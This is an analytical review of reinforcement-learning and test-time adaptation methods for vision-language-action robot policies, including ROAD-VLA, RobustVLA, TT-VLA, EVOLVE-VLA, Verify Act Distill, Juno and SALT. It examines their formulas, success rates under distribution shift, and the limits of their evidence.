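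Â_t = Σ_l (γλ)^l · [r_{t+l} + γV(s_{t+l+1}) − V(s_{t+l})]

Here r is any reward received at that step. Wang and colleagues use λ = 0.95, so a surprise ten steps later counts about 54% as much as an immediate one.

The sign of the advantage sets the direction of PPO's update, and a ratio ρ limits its size. This ratio is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the robot took it. PPO maximizes

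min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

With the common setting ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20% more likely. For OpenVLA, an action's probability is the product of its seven token probabilities, so all seven tokens share one advantage.

### What practice adds to demonstrations

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, called RL4VLA after its code, supplied the PPO recipe and test environments for ROAD-VLA. The RL4VLA team first fine-tuned OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations, which roughly halved the PPO training it needed afterwards. They attached a small critic to OpenVLA's internal features. Using a separate critic network gave similar rewards, but training was 35% slower and used 83% more memory. PPO also did better than two methods common in language-model training: GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average score of a group of attempts, and DPO,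 which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts.

In these environments, the robot receives a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object, and 1.0 for placing it. These rewards are sparse, but a failed attempt with a good grasp still earns more than one in which the arm never touched anything.

The team compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 demonstrations. Using more demonstrations than that did not help. The training scenes varied the table surface, the object and the positions. Under these training conditions, PPO succeeded in 93.8% of attempts and the supervised policy in 78.1%.

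The gap was much wider when the arm started with randomized joint angles, with PPO succeeding 79.7% of the time and the supervised policy 33.9%. Relative to its normal success rate, PPO fell by 15% and the supervised policy by 57%. The drops were similar when the object jumped to a new place at the fifth step, at 21% and 63%. This similarity isn't surprising, since OpenVLA has no memory of earlier images, and after the jump its input shows an arm in an unfamiliar position relative to the object.

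The PPO policy had encountered many such positions during training. Its attempts covered more of the workspace, and it learned to recover from failed grasps. The supervised policy sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. However, its demonstrations came from motion-planning software, so it may have seen less variety than human recordings would have offered.

PPO training helped less with visual changes. When a strong, changing texture covered the object, plate and arm, PPO lost 33% of its successes and the supervised policy 29%. RL4VLA suggests that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond the variety in the training scenes. That seems reasonable, because a robot that wanders off course sees new positions but no new textures. *π_RL* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to the flow-based models π0 and π0.5, likewise found smaller gains under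 these visual shifts than in the training setting.

### How ROAD-VLA builds its teacher

Wang and colleagues object that PPO uses the advantage only as a single number that scales the update for the sampled action. They want to give the network a complete target for every token, as in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. They have no better robot policy to use as the teacher, so ROAD-VLA creates a teacher by slightly altering the student.

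ROAD-VLA starts with two critics, one that learns alongside the policy and one that comes from a finished PPO run and stays frozen. Their advantage estimates may differ in scale, so the algorithm shifts and rescales the frozen critic's estimates to match the mean and spread of the learning critic's.

A gate then checks whether the two estimates have the same sign. If they do, the algorithm averages them, so 0.6 and 1.0 become 0.8. If they don't, it discards the frozen critic's estimate, so if that estimate is −0.3 and the other is 0.6, it keeps 0.6. This limits the damage when the frozen critic's estimates become outdated as the policy improves. The two estimates had the same sign about 90% of the time early in training and 71–75% of the time at the end.

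The algorithm then computes the weight ω by subtracting the batch average from each combined advantage, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to between −2 and +2.

For each of the seven tokens, OpenVLA computes a score called a logit for every one of the 256 bins, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. ROAD-VLA adds ω to the logit of the bin that the robot actually chose and leaves the other 255 logits unchanged. If the chosen bin had probability p, the teacher gives it the probability

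q = p·e^ω / (1 − p + p·e^ω)

If a token has a probability of 0.20, the formula gives 1.48 / 2.28, or about 0.65, at ω = +2, and 0.027 / 0.827, or about 0.03, at ω = −2. The other bins share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

Training moves the student towards this teacher by minimizing the average difference over all T steps and K = 7 tokens:

L = (1/TK) · Σ_t Σ_k KL(q_{t,k} ‖ p_{t,k})

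KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q·log(q/p), which is zero when q and p are identical. The printed algorithm minimizes only this loss. However, the listed settings include a coefficient of 0.5 for it, and Wang and colleagues mention PPO's exploration bonus when they describe both methods, so they probably added the KL loss to the PPO loss in their experiments.

### How much does the teacher know?

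Wang and colleagues describe the result as dense supervision for every token, meaning that each token has a target for all 256 bins, whereas PPO gives it one number. But all seven tokens of an action still receive the same ω, just as they share one advantage in PPO. If the gripper closed too early during an otherwise good movement, the teacher can't single out the gripper token. It also doesn't distinguish among the bins that the robot didn't try, since it only scales their probabilities up or down together.

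The formulas in fact imply that, for a fixed teacher, the distillation loss pushes the logits of each token in exactly the direction of an ordinary policy-gradient update. Only the strength differs. In place of the advantage, the update has the weight

w = p(e^ω − 1) / (1 − p + p·e^ω)

At ω = +2, this value is 0.56 for a token with probability 0.20 and 0.06 for one with probability 0.01. At ω = −2, it is −0.21 for a probability of 0.20 and −3.5 for a probability of 0.90. ROAD-VLA therefore promotes rare choices weakly and pushes hardest against high-probability choices that turned out badly. This is a sensible adjustment to PPO, but it does not get new information from the reward.

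The strong negative updates may explain why ignoring negative weights lowered success. In the environment with several unfamiliar objects, success under shift fell from 63% to 57% when training used only positive weights, and normal success fell from 80% to 67%. (The main text calls the two versions equally good, which these figures contradict.) Strong negative updates would also fit the finding that ROAD-VLA's choices remained slightly more varied than PPO's at the end of training, with an entropy of 3.24 nats against 3.15.

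### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from distillation. Let π be the policy before the update, π′ the policy after it, q the teacher and J the expected reward. Then

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + E[βτ·KL(q ‖ π) − √2·B·√KL(q ‖ π′)] − ε_cal

E is an average over the situations that the new policy encounters, and τ is 1 in the experiments. The first KL term measures how much the teacher differs from the old policy, and therefore how much there is to gain. The second measures how much the new policy still differs from the teacher after copying it. B is an upper limit on the size of any true advantage.

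The constants β and ε_cal come from the main assumption, that the critics are well calibrated. On average over the teacher's actions, the true advantage must be at least β times the reward that shaped the teacher (measured relative to the student's average), minus an error of at most ε_cal. This must hold in the situations the new policy will encounter, and nobody can check that before the update.

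Even with perfect critics, the guarantee requires the new policy to match the teacher closely. If β and B are 1, ε_cal is 0, and the teacher is 0.1 away from the old policy, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the new policy ends up less than 0.005 from the teacher. The new policy must therefore close more than 95% of the distance, which a single small training step is unlikely to do. The policy may still improve, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

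The theorem also does not limit how much performance an update can lose under a new shift. J(π) and J(π′) both refer to the same environment, and the proof does not relate it to any other. An update could raise success from 60% to 70% in the training scenes, lower it from 40% to 30% after someone moves the camera, and still be consistent with the theorem. Ruling this out would require an assumption about how the critics and the policy respond to the moved camera, and Wang and colleagues make none.

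### Seven environments, four points

The seven test environments come from RL4VLA, and each involves putting an object on a plate or another receptacle. The table gives success rates under shift, in per cent. The results in the supervised and first PPO columns come from the RL4VLA team, and those in the last two columns come from Wang and colleagues, who averaged them over three random seeds.

| What changes | Supervised (RL4VLA) | PPO (RL4VLA) | PPO (Wang) | ROAD-VLA |
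|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 87 | 92 |
| Flickering texture on object, plate and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 65 | 69 |
| Flickering texture over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 66 | 70 |
| Two unfamiliar objects, one of them the target | 29.7 | 57.8 | 61 | 63 |
| Two unfamiliar receptacles, one of them the target | 45.8 | 59.9 | 57 | 62 |
| Unusual starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 75 | 79 |
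| Object jumps at the fifth step | 28.6 | 74.5 | 73 | 77 |
| Average | 45.2 | 69.4 | 69 | 73 |

ROAD-VLA beats Wang and colleagues' own PPO in every row, by four points on average. It also leads in normal conditions, 88% to 85%, so its degradation margin is only slightly smaller, at 14.6 points against 16.3. More than half of the four-point gain under shift therefore also appears in normal conditions.

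Both methods started at 27–31% under shift. PPO gained about 40 points and ROAD-VLA about 44, so plain PPO achieved roughly nine tenths of ROAD-VLA's gain.

Most of that common rise probably comes from the robot learning the task rather than adapting to the shift. *RL with ManiSkill Benchmark*, published by RLinf, an open-source framework for this kind of training, gives the relevant figures (ManiSkill is the simulator). The model fine-tuned on 140 demonstrations succeeded in 53.9% of attempts in normal conditions and 39.1% under shift. After RL4VLA's PPO training, the success rates were 93.8% and 79.2%. Both rose by about 40 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 15. By the formula for the share of lost success regained, PPO would have recovered 270% of the loss, which shows only that the starting policy still had much of the basic task to learn.

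The strength of the PPO baseline also matters. RLinf trained the same model using PPO with larger batches and reached 81.9% under shift, 2.8 points above RL4VLA's version. An ordinary change to PPO's settings can therefore improve performance almost as much as ROAD-VLA does.

ROAD-VLA's lead over PPO may also depend on its frozen critic. With only the learning critic, smoothed success under shift ended at about 78% instead of 84% with the unfamiliar table, and at 67% instead of 75% with the jumping object. Both drops are larger than ROAD-VLA's average lead.

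### Trained under the shift, or only tested there?

Wang and colleagues present ROAD-VLA as online adaptation to a target environment, but they don't state which scenes the policies practised in. The results show adaptation if the policies practised under the shift, but if they practised only in normal scenes, the results show that better preparation carries over to conditions the robot has not experienced.

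The two PPO columns are similar, which suggests that Wang and colleagues' policies did not train in the shifted scenes. RL4VLA's PPO policy trained only in the normal setting and averaged 69.4%, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' 69%. Training in the shifted scenes should have produced a higher score. *ManiSkill OOD Evaluation*, RLinf's guide to its version of the benchmark, also uses the main scene with training objects as the normal condition and 13 variants with test objects as the shifted ones.

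Other details suggest that Wang and colleagues trained policies separately in each environment. They give the training time for a run "on" the environment with texture over the whole image. Their normal success rates for PPO also vary from 78% to 89% across the environments, which would be odd if they had tested one set of policies once under normal conditions. Perhaps they trained each policy in a familiar version of its environment and then tested it in an unfamiliar version. This is technically possible, since the guide shows that RLinf also runs three of the variants with training objects. In the two-object environment, PPO's "normal" rate of 78% is also close to the 75% that the RL4VLA team measured with two familiar objects.

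The published descriptions do not settle the matter, and the answer also affects how strong the evidence for the four-point lead is. One result in the paper is 4.68%, which is three successes in 64, so each evaluation probably had 64 attempts per seed. With 192 attempts over three seeds, the difference between two success rates near 70% has a standard error of almost five points, so no single row of the table is convincing by itself. Winning all seven tests would be good evidence if each test used separately trained policies. But if the same three policies per method were used in all seven, one lucky training run could have raised every row.

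### Why text hints failed

Before settling on advantages, Wang and colleagues tried to make a better teacher by giving the model written hints. One version described where things were, for instance that the carrot was below and to the right of the gripper. A second added a plan for the whole task. Another gave, as numbers, the movement made at the most similar moment in a past success.

With the unfamiliar table, students of the first two teachers succeeded in 4.68% of attempts and students of the third in 75.8%, while PPO reached 87.2%. The success rate before training was 27–31%, so the first two teachers' hints made the policy worse than it was before training.

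Wang and colleagues suggest that training on robot data weakens a model's ability to reason about text, and that words are too imprecise to guide motor commands. The better result with written-out movements fits this explanation. A simpler one is also possible. OpenVLA learned from short instructions, so a paragraph of spatial description is unfamiliar input and may make its actions worse. Distillation then teaches the student to copy those worse actions. Measuring how often the teacher succeeds with the hints would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test.

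### Rewarding different ways to succeed

Wang and colleagues think ROAD-VLA's more varied choices help it recover from errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea more directly in *Many Ways to Succeed* and found that as π0 and π0.5 learn from reward, their attempts become more alike overall, but their successful attempts become more diverse. An ordinary reward doesn't encourage that diversity, because it is the same for every success.

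The DRIVE method compares attempts that start from the same situation and gives a bonus only to successes that differ from the rest of the group. The comparison accounts for differences in speed, so a robot can't get the bonus by making the same movement more slowly.

Across three simulated benchmarks, DRIVE raised average success under shift from 48.1% to 53.4% for π0 and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5, compared with the same training without the bonus. On a physical two-armed robot, the average over two tasks and three kinds of shift rose from 64.1% to 73.3%. These results support the idea that learning several ways to do a task helps when one of them stops working, though the benefit was small for π0.5, the stronger model.

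Li, Liu and colleagues also argue that the bonus can't change which policy is best. I'm sceptical of the proof, because it relies on a standard result that requires the bonus to be zero at the end of an attempt, which is when the robot receives this one. A policy that succeeds in varied ways could outscore one that succeeds slightly more often but always in the same way.

### Penalizing sensitivity: the other RobustVLA

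ROAD-VLA changes how the policy learns from reward, but its loss contains nothing about disturbances. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address disturbances explicitly. Their method is also called RobustVLA, but it is unrelated to Guo and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes on demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' version learns from task reward and adds two penalties to the PPO loss:

L = L_PPO + α·E[min(‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖², G)] + β·E[‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖²]

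The α term penalizes the policy if a small change in the observation s would greatly change the probability of its action a. G caps the penalty. The β term discourages updates that greatly change the average action μ. Training also adds noise to the images and actions. In the version with a curriculum, the noise grows when the robot's success rate is high and shrinks when it is low.

The algorithm makes several attempts from the same start and compares each score with the average of the others, so it needs no critic. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1 and that of each failure is −1/3.

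Unlike the ROAD-VLA theorem, Zhang and colleagues' analysis does include the size of the disturbance. It limits how far the policy's expected reward J(π) falls below that of an expert policy π*:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ O(H·L_r·L_f^H) · (ε_offline + Σδ_i + λε_s + σ√d)

The terms in brackets are the policy's initial error, the sum of its changes over all updates, its sensitivity λ times the observation noise ε_s, and the action noise σ scaled by the number of action dimensions d. L_r and L_f limit how sharply the reward and the next state can respond to a small change, and H is the number of steps.

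The bound explains the choice of penalties but is a poor guide to actual success rates. With L_f = 1.05 and 200 steps, the factor L_f^H is about 17,000, while the loss in success cannot exceed 100 percentage points. The assumption of smooth responses also fails when a gripper either catches an object or misses it, and when the reward jumps from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the Σδ_i term would favour a policy that never learns, because any update loosens the bound.

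RobustVLA's measured gains were modest. On LIBERO with disturbed images, it averaged 82.5%, against 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement-learning method without the penalties, and 80.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, which learned only from demonstrations. Under action noise, RobustVLA scored 54.8%, OpenVLA-OFT 53.5% and RIPT-VLA 50.5%, so reinforcement learning without the penalties did worse than learning from demonstrations alone.

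A rotated image combined with action noise produced a clearer difference. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.5%, RIPT-VLA 78.2%, RobustVLA 78.7%, and RobustVLA with a curriculum of gradually increasing noise 82.1%. The penalties alone added only half a point to RIPT-VLA's score, and the curriculum added another 3.4 points. But the curriculum brought no benefit when image and action disturbances were tested separately.

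In a test closer to adaptation, Zhang and colleagues took a policy trained on LIBERO's goal suite and trained it further on individual tasks with a rotated image and action noise. RobustVLA gained 8 points at opening a drawer and 16 at placing a bowl after a small number of attempts, whereas RIPT-VLA's performance declined during training. If that pattern holds more widely, maximizing task reward under a disturbance isn't always enough to adapt to it.

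### The price of practice

Each ROAD-VLA run uses 850,000 simulated steps, or about 10,600 attempts of 80 steps, with 64 attempts running in parallel. On one Nvidia H100 processor, PPO takes 25.4 hours and ROAD-VLA takes 40.8 hours. ROAD-VLA also needs a frozen critic, which by default comes from a complete PPO run, so the two runs together take about 66 hours and 1.7 million steps. Wang and colleagues do not report how well PPO performs with that much training. They did find that critics from earlier in the PPO run worked about as well, so a shorter preliminary run might be enough.

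A physical arm can't run attempts in parallel this way. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions per second, 850,000 steps would take 39 hours of continuous movement. Someone would also have to judge all 10,600 attempts, unless the robot could estimate its own reward.

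## Learning at deployment without a true reward

In simulation, PPO learns from a program that checks whether the object is on the plate. A robot in someone's kitchen rarely has that information. It can instead estimate its progress from camera images, score possible actions before it moves, or learn from recordings of what its actions did. Two of the four methods below still require information about which attempts succeeded, although neither uses a conventional reward.

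### A reward after every action

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, estimate progress with VLAC, an existing vision-language model that judges how far a robot has got with a task. (They are not the team behind LIBERO.) Their method, TT-VLA, gives VLAC the images so far and the instruction, and VLAC returns a number p between 0 and 1. The reward for an action is the change in that number:

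r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

Suppose a robot is carrying a banana to a plate. VLAC's estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.64 as the gripper approaches the plate, then drops to 0.61 as it drifts away. The first action gets a reward of +0.04 and the second gets −0.03. TT-VLA then makes the first action more likely in similar situations and the second less likely.

TT-VLA uses PPO without a critic, because one attempt provides too little data to train one. It treats each action's immediate reward as its advantage and ignores later rewards. It updates a small set of LoRA weights every eight steps, or about 20 times in a 160-step attempt. Each new attempt starts from the original weights.

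This makes the method quick but short-sighted. If the gripper has closed beside the banana, the robot has to open it and back away before trying again. That may lower the estimated progress, and TT-VLA would then discourage the right move. Liu and colleagues tested a version that also counts rewards from later steps. With an unfamiliar table surface, that version succeeded in 55.0% of attempts, compared with 57.1% for the short-sighted version, a difference of five attempts in 240.

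They also offer a mathematical reason for dropping the critic. If the critic's value is always the remaining progress, 1 − p, then every gain in progress reduces that value by the same amount. The two changes cancel, so the advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing. The algebra is correct, but the value would always equal 1 − p only if the robot always finished the task. A trained critic would estimate how much more progress the robot is likely to make, and that estimate can fall when the gripper knocks the banana out of reach. The practical objection, that there is too little data, is a better reason to drop the critic.

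TT-VLA needs the probability of each action, so Liu and colleagues applied it only to models that output tokens, such as OpenVLA.

### Small gains from a single attempt

The simulated tests come from RL4VLA and cover 15 kinds of shift. OpenVLA's average success rate across them rose from 38.6% to 41.3%, Nora's from 23.8% to 26.4%, and TraceVLA's from 46.3% to 47.7%. OpenVLA-RL, which RL4VLA had already trained with PPO, went from 77.3% to 79.2%. PPO with a true reward had raised OpenVLA's success rate by about 40 points on these tests, but only after a long training run.

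Liu and colleagues highlight a 44.4% relative gain for Nora when the object jumps to a new place. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 10.8%, or from 18 to 26 successes in 240 attempts.

TT-VLA reports no success rates for the training conditions, so it is hard to calculate how much of the lost success the method regained. RL4VLA measured 93.8% for its PPO policy under those conditions. If that figure applies to OpenVLA-RL, TT-VLA regained about 11% of the success that model had lost. The test closest to the training conditions adds a second familiar object to the table, and none of the four models did worse on it with TT-VLA.

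The results are a little surprising in their consistency. Of the 60 combinations of model and shift, 56 improved, four stayed the same and none got worse. With 240 attempts per policy in each comparison and true gains of about two points, more than a quarter of the comparisons should have come out negative by chance if the attempts were independent. The frozen and adapted policies may have started from identical scenes, which would reduce the noise. The team also used two LoRA sizes and three learning rates, and the gains would be inflated if they picked the best settings separately for each test.

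Liu and colleagues report improvements over frozen OpenVLA in nine tests on a physical Franka arm. Each test had ten attempts, so one extra success raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

### Scoring whole attempts

*EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) also uses VLAC but updates the policy only after an attempt ends. The robot makes several attempts from the same start, with extra randomness in its choice of actions. VLAC gives each attempt one score, and GRPO compares that score with the group's average. If four attempts score 80, 60, 40 and 20, the average is 50, so GRPO makes the actions of the first two more likely and those of the last two less likely. If VLAC overrates all four by ten points, the comparison doesn't change.

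VLAC can compare two images and return a number from −100 to 100 for how much closer the second is to the goal. Comparing the first image of a long attempt with the last proved unreliable. EVOLVE-VLA therefore stores a milestone image at regular intervals, for example every 64 steps, and compares each milestone with the one before. It combines the results c_i into a running score v_i, which starts at 0:

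v_i = v_{i−1} + (100 − v_{i−1}) · c_i / 100

Comparisons of 40, 50 and −20 take the score to 40, then 70, then 64. A negative result lowers the score less as the score approaches 100, so one bad estimate doesn't erase a good attempt's score. But an attempt that really does fail late also keeps a high score. If the robot drops the cup at a score of 90 and VLAC correctly returns −50, the score only falls to 85.

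The score also determines when an attempt ends, because the robot stops once its estimated progress passes a threshold. If the estimate is too high, the robot can stop before finishing the task and still be rewarded. To limit such errors, Bai and colleagues start with short attempts and gradually lengthen them, so the policy learns the early part of a task first.

On LIBERO, EVOLVE-VLA raised the success rate by 8.6 percentage points on long tasks and by 22.0 points when the policy had started from one demonstration per task. On tasks for which it had no demonstrations, the success rate rose from 0 to 20.8%. These are good results for learning a task with little human help, but they provide little evidence about recovery from a moved camera or a weak motor, because the policy was still learning the task.

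### Eight candidates, one action

A flow-matching model produces a different action chunk from each sample of random noise, so a robot can generate several chunks and choose among them before it moves. *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) does this with SmolVLA and then trains the model on the result.

At each replan, SmolVLA generates eight chunks of 50 actions. A second network, the verifier, scores the first ten actions of each. The team had trained it on recordings of successful attempts to prefer candidates close to the recorded movement. The robot then executes a weighted average of the eight, with weights

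w_i ∝ exp((s_i − s_max) / 0.3σ)

where s_i is a candidate's score, s_max the best score and σ the spread of the eight scores. A candidate half a σ below the best gets about a fifth of the best one's weight, and a candidate a full σ below gets about a twenty-eighth. If the best candidate moves the gripper 10 mm to the left and the only close rival moves it 14 mm, the robot moves it about 10.6 mm.

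Averaging the candidates helped in practice. On LIBERO's long tasks, an early version of SmolVLA succeeded in 44.2% of attempts with the average and 34.4% when the robot executed the top-scoring candidate. Averaging could still steer the robot into an obstacle if one candidate passes it on the left and another on the right.

The robot makes ten attempts at a task in this way. Hiratsuka and colleagues keep the images and averaged chunks from only the successful attempts, about 111 pairs per task. They then train 0.37 million LoRA parameters for 200 steps, with the averaged chunk as the flow-matching target. Afterwards, SmolVLA can again generate one chunk per replan without the verifier.

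This method doesn't need a reward for each action, but it does need an accurate success-or-failure label for each attempt, which the simulator provided in these experiments.

### What survives without the verifier

The main test used a SmolVLA trained for only 5,000 steps, as a stand-in for a policy not yet suited to its surroundings. It succeeded in 54.1% of attempts on LIBERO with one candidate and 76.4% with eight. After distillation, it reached 70.6% with one candidate, keeping 74% of the 22.3-point gain without the extra computation. With eight candidates, the distilled model reached 82.3%.

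More than half of the improvement SmolVLA kept did not require a verifier. It reached 63.7% when it generated one chunk at a time and was trained on its own successful attempts. Using the verifier added another 6.9 points, partly because more of the ten attempts succeeded.

The robot executes only ten of the 50 planned actions before it replans, so the other 40 are untested. A variation in the appendix trained on the executed ten alone and did better than the main method. It raised single-candidate success to 74.1%, which is 90% of the original gain.

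A better-trained policy had less to learn. After 10,000 training steps, SmolVLA rose from 83.2% to 86.2% with one candidate and to 90.4% with eight, so with one candidate it kept only about 42% of the eight-candidate gain.

Hiratsuka and colleagues tested this second version under shift on 140 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Success rose from 20.7% to 24.5%, close to the 24.7% that eight candidates achieved without any training. Training thus preserved almost all of the benefit of using eight candidates, but the 3.8-point rise recovered only about 6% of the success lost relative to the 83.2% on ordinary LIBERO.

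In 66 of the 140 tasks, all ten attempts failed, so the method had no successes to learn from and left the policy unchanged. If the gain came entirely from the other 74 tasks, it averaged about seven points there. This seriously limits any method that learns from its own successes, because the worst shifts produce the fewest successes.

### Failed attempts as recordings

*Juno* makes some use of the failures. If the lights flicker and the gripper closes beside the cube, the robot should not imitate that action, but the recording still accurately shows what happens when the gripper closes there.

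Juno learns from such recordings with a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. One part of it, the encoder, turns each image into a state, a short list of numbers c_t. Another part, the predictor g, takes that state and the executed action a_t and predicts the next state. Training minimizes

error(g(c_t, a_t), c_{t+1}) + λR(c)

The prediction error would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same state, and the second term, R, prevents that.

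After the robot has made its 40 attempts in the new conditions, the team trains the world model on all usable recordings, successful or not, and freezes it. They then train the policy on the successful attempts alone. The policy learns to reproduce the actions and to predict the states that followed, as the updated world model encodes them. The team updates the world model first because the policy would otherwise learn from inaccurate encodings of the noisy images.

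Juno-TTT does all its training offline, before the test, so it adapts the robot between deployments rather than during one. This is useful if the new conditions last.

On the physical arm, the frozen policy succeeded in all 20 attempts under nominal conditions. With image noise, adaptation raised successes from 8 to 13 in 20, recovering 42% of the lost success. With changing light, it raised them from 11 to 14, recovering 33%. These shares are larger than those reported in the simulated studies, but 20 attempts is a small sample. If adaptation had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one with image noise would still appear about one time in five, and one at least as large as the one with changing light would appear about half the time.

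It is also unclear how much the world model contributed. At the frozen policy's success rates, 40 attempts would yield about 16 successes under noise and 22 under changing light. Training on those successes alone might have helped, as it did for SmolVLA, but *Juno* does not report a comparison with that approach. Noise and changing light also do not alter how the arm or the objects respond to a command. A heavier cube or a weaker motor would test more directly whether the world model can learn new dynamics.

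*Juno* describes the procedure as free of task rewards, but the second stage uses only "verified" successes. A correct verdict of success or failure provides the same information as a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of an attempt. The paper doesn't state who or what judges success on the physical robot.

### What each method needs

| Method | Feedback | Attempts needed | When the weights change | Nominal performance |
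|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT-VLA | Estimated progress after each action | Only the current one | Every 8 steps | No figures |
| EVOLVE-VLA | Estimated progress over a whole attempt | A group from the same start for each update | After each group | Higher on LIBERO, where it practised |
| Verify, Act, Distill | Verifier's scores and true success labels | 10 per task | Once, after the 10 | 54.1% to 70.6%, or 83.2% to 86.2% for the better-trained model |
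| Juno-TTT | Recorded images and actions, and success labels | 40 per condition on the physical arm | Offline, after the 40 | 68.5% to 72.7% in simulation |

The nominal gains in the last two rows come from policies that also adapted under nominal conditions, so they don't show whether a policy gets worse under nominal conditions after adapting to a shift. Neither Hiratsuka and colleagues nor the Juno team tested that. Hiratsuka and colleagues train separate, removable LoRA weights for each task, so any damage need not be permanent. Even without a shift, though, their main method lowered performance on 5 of the 40 LIBERO tasks.

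### When the estimate is wrong

A TT-VLA attempt lasts 160 steps, so if progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, the reward for each action is about 0.006. An error of 0.01 in a single progress estimate is larger than that and can turn a reward into a penalty. The harmful errors are those that change from one image to the next, such as when the gripper briefly hides the banana, because a constant error cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the next.

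The optimizer may make this worse. TT-VLA uses AdamW, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a batch of tiny, mostly random rewards can change the weights about as much as a batch with a clear signal. Liu and colleagues found that OpenVLA did slightly worse than the frozen policy in all three of their tests when they updated it after every step, and slightly better when they updated it every eight steps. Noisy individual rewards would explain this pattern, though the differences are small. EVOLVE-VLA's widely spaced milestones similarly help because more real progress separates the two images.

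A shift can also affect the estimator, because VLAC receives the same noisy or badly lit images as the policy. Its estimates may therefore become least reliable when the policy most depends on them. TT-VLA's small gains could be due to poor estimates or too few updates, and researchers can't tell which from success rates alone. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, which researchers could use to check VLAC's estimates in each shifted scene.

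VLAC also reads the instruction, so a rewording that misleads the policy might mislead VLAC too. TT-VLA's results show no sign of this, as all four models improved by 0.6 to 3.3 points with unfamiliar phrasings. But these figures are averages over 16 sentence templates, and the failures Watts and Cui found came from particular words.

A reward signal can be wrong even without noise. Liu and colleagues tried two methods from language models as alternatives to estimated progress. TTRL generates several answers and rewards those that agree with the majority, while TLM trains the model to assign the instruction a higher probability. With both methods, OpenVLA did worse than its frozen version in all three tests, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as smaller gains than TT-VLA's. With TTRL and an unfamiliar object, for example, it fell from 45.0% to 41.8%. If a model misjudges where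 a cup is, most of its answers will share the mistake, and rewarding agreement will reinforce it. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning driven by the model's own confidence, which carries a similar risk when the model is confidently wrong.

Given two candidates from the 5,000-step policy, the verifier in *Verify, Act, Distill* picked the one closer to the recorded movement 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73% for the 10,000-step policy, whose candidates are more alike. Closeness to a recording is only a proxy for success, since a different path to the cup may work just as well.

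More computation does not fix a weak verifier. When Hiratsuka and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 64, the best available candidate was much better, but the robot succeeded less often. In another test, a verifier that scores predicted future states ranked only 60% of pairs correctly for their best-trained policy. Using it to choose among candidates lowered success on long tasks from 90% to 79%.

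They also used the verifier's rankings as a reward to train a small network that adjusts the noise from which SmolVLA generates its actions. With the verifier that scores predicted states, the adjustments kept growing and success fell to 18%. Capping the size of the adjustments brought success back to 63%. A more general safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, was less useful because it also prevented helpful changes.

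The true success label was the most important safeguard. When the team trained SmolVLA on all ten attempts, including the failures, the gain on LIBERO-Plus shrank from 3.9 points to 0.7, indistinguishable from zero. Under shift, then, the verifier's scores alone did not measurably improve the policy. Hiratsuka and colleagues also acknowledge that they apply every update without first checking whether it helps, a check that VANE adds.

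A physical robot would need a person or a detector to supply those labels, and a detector's errors do the most harm when successes are rare. For example, a hypothetical detector might recognize 90% of successes and wrongly accept 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the detector accepts 72 successes and 2 failures, so about 3% of the attempts used for training are failures. If a shift in conditions cuts the robot's successes to 20 in 100, the detector accepts 18 successes and 8 failures, and the share of failures rises to about 31%.

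## A camera disturbed in mid-task: SALT

Lee and colleagues designed SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories) for a robot whose camera images degrade partway through an attempt. The robot has to finish the attempt without being told what kind of disturbance has occurred or when it began. It has no time to collect practice attempts the way Juno-TTT does, and a progress estimate like TT-VLA's would come from the same degraded images. SALT's training signal is the plan that the robot made just before the images changed, so it needs no reward, success label or second model.

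### Learning from the unused actions

SmolVLA predicts actions in chunks of 50, and in these simulations the robot executes the first eight before it replans. The 42 unused actions cover the same moments as the first 42 actions of the new chunk, and SALT trains the policy to reproduce the unused actions there.

Suppose the images blur between two replans. The old chunk, made from a sharp image, moves the gripper left towards a cup, while the new chunk, made from a blurred image, moves it straight ahead. SALT adjusts some of the network's weights, using the blurred image as the input and the 42 actions left over from the old chunk as the target. It then replaces the new chunk with another generated from the same blurred image. The robot executes the first eight actions of this regenerated chunk, and the other 42 become the target at the next replan.

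So only the first target after the onset comes from a sharp image. The policy produces later targets from blurred images, but by then it has already learned from the sharp one.

A simpler option would be to ignore the camera and continue with the old plan. That would work for at most 42 actions, about two seconds at LIBERO's 20 actions per second, and the robot couldn't correct any errors during that time.

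### What the update changes

The loss is the ordinary flow-matching loss with the leftover Y in place of a demonstration:

E‖M ⊙ (v(Y^τ, o, s, g) − (Y − ε))‖²

Here v is the network, Y^τ the mixture of Y and random noise ε, o the current, disturbed observation, s the state of the robot's joints and g the instruction. The mask M is 1 for the 42 actions that have a target and 0 for the last eight, which have none. (For SmolVLA, Lee and colleagues run τ in the opposite direction. This reverses some signs but doesn't change the method.)

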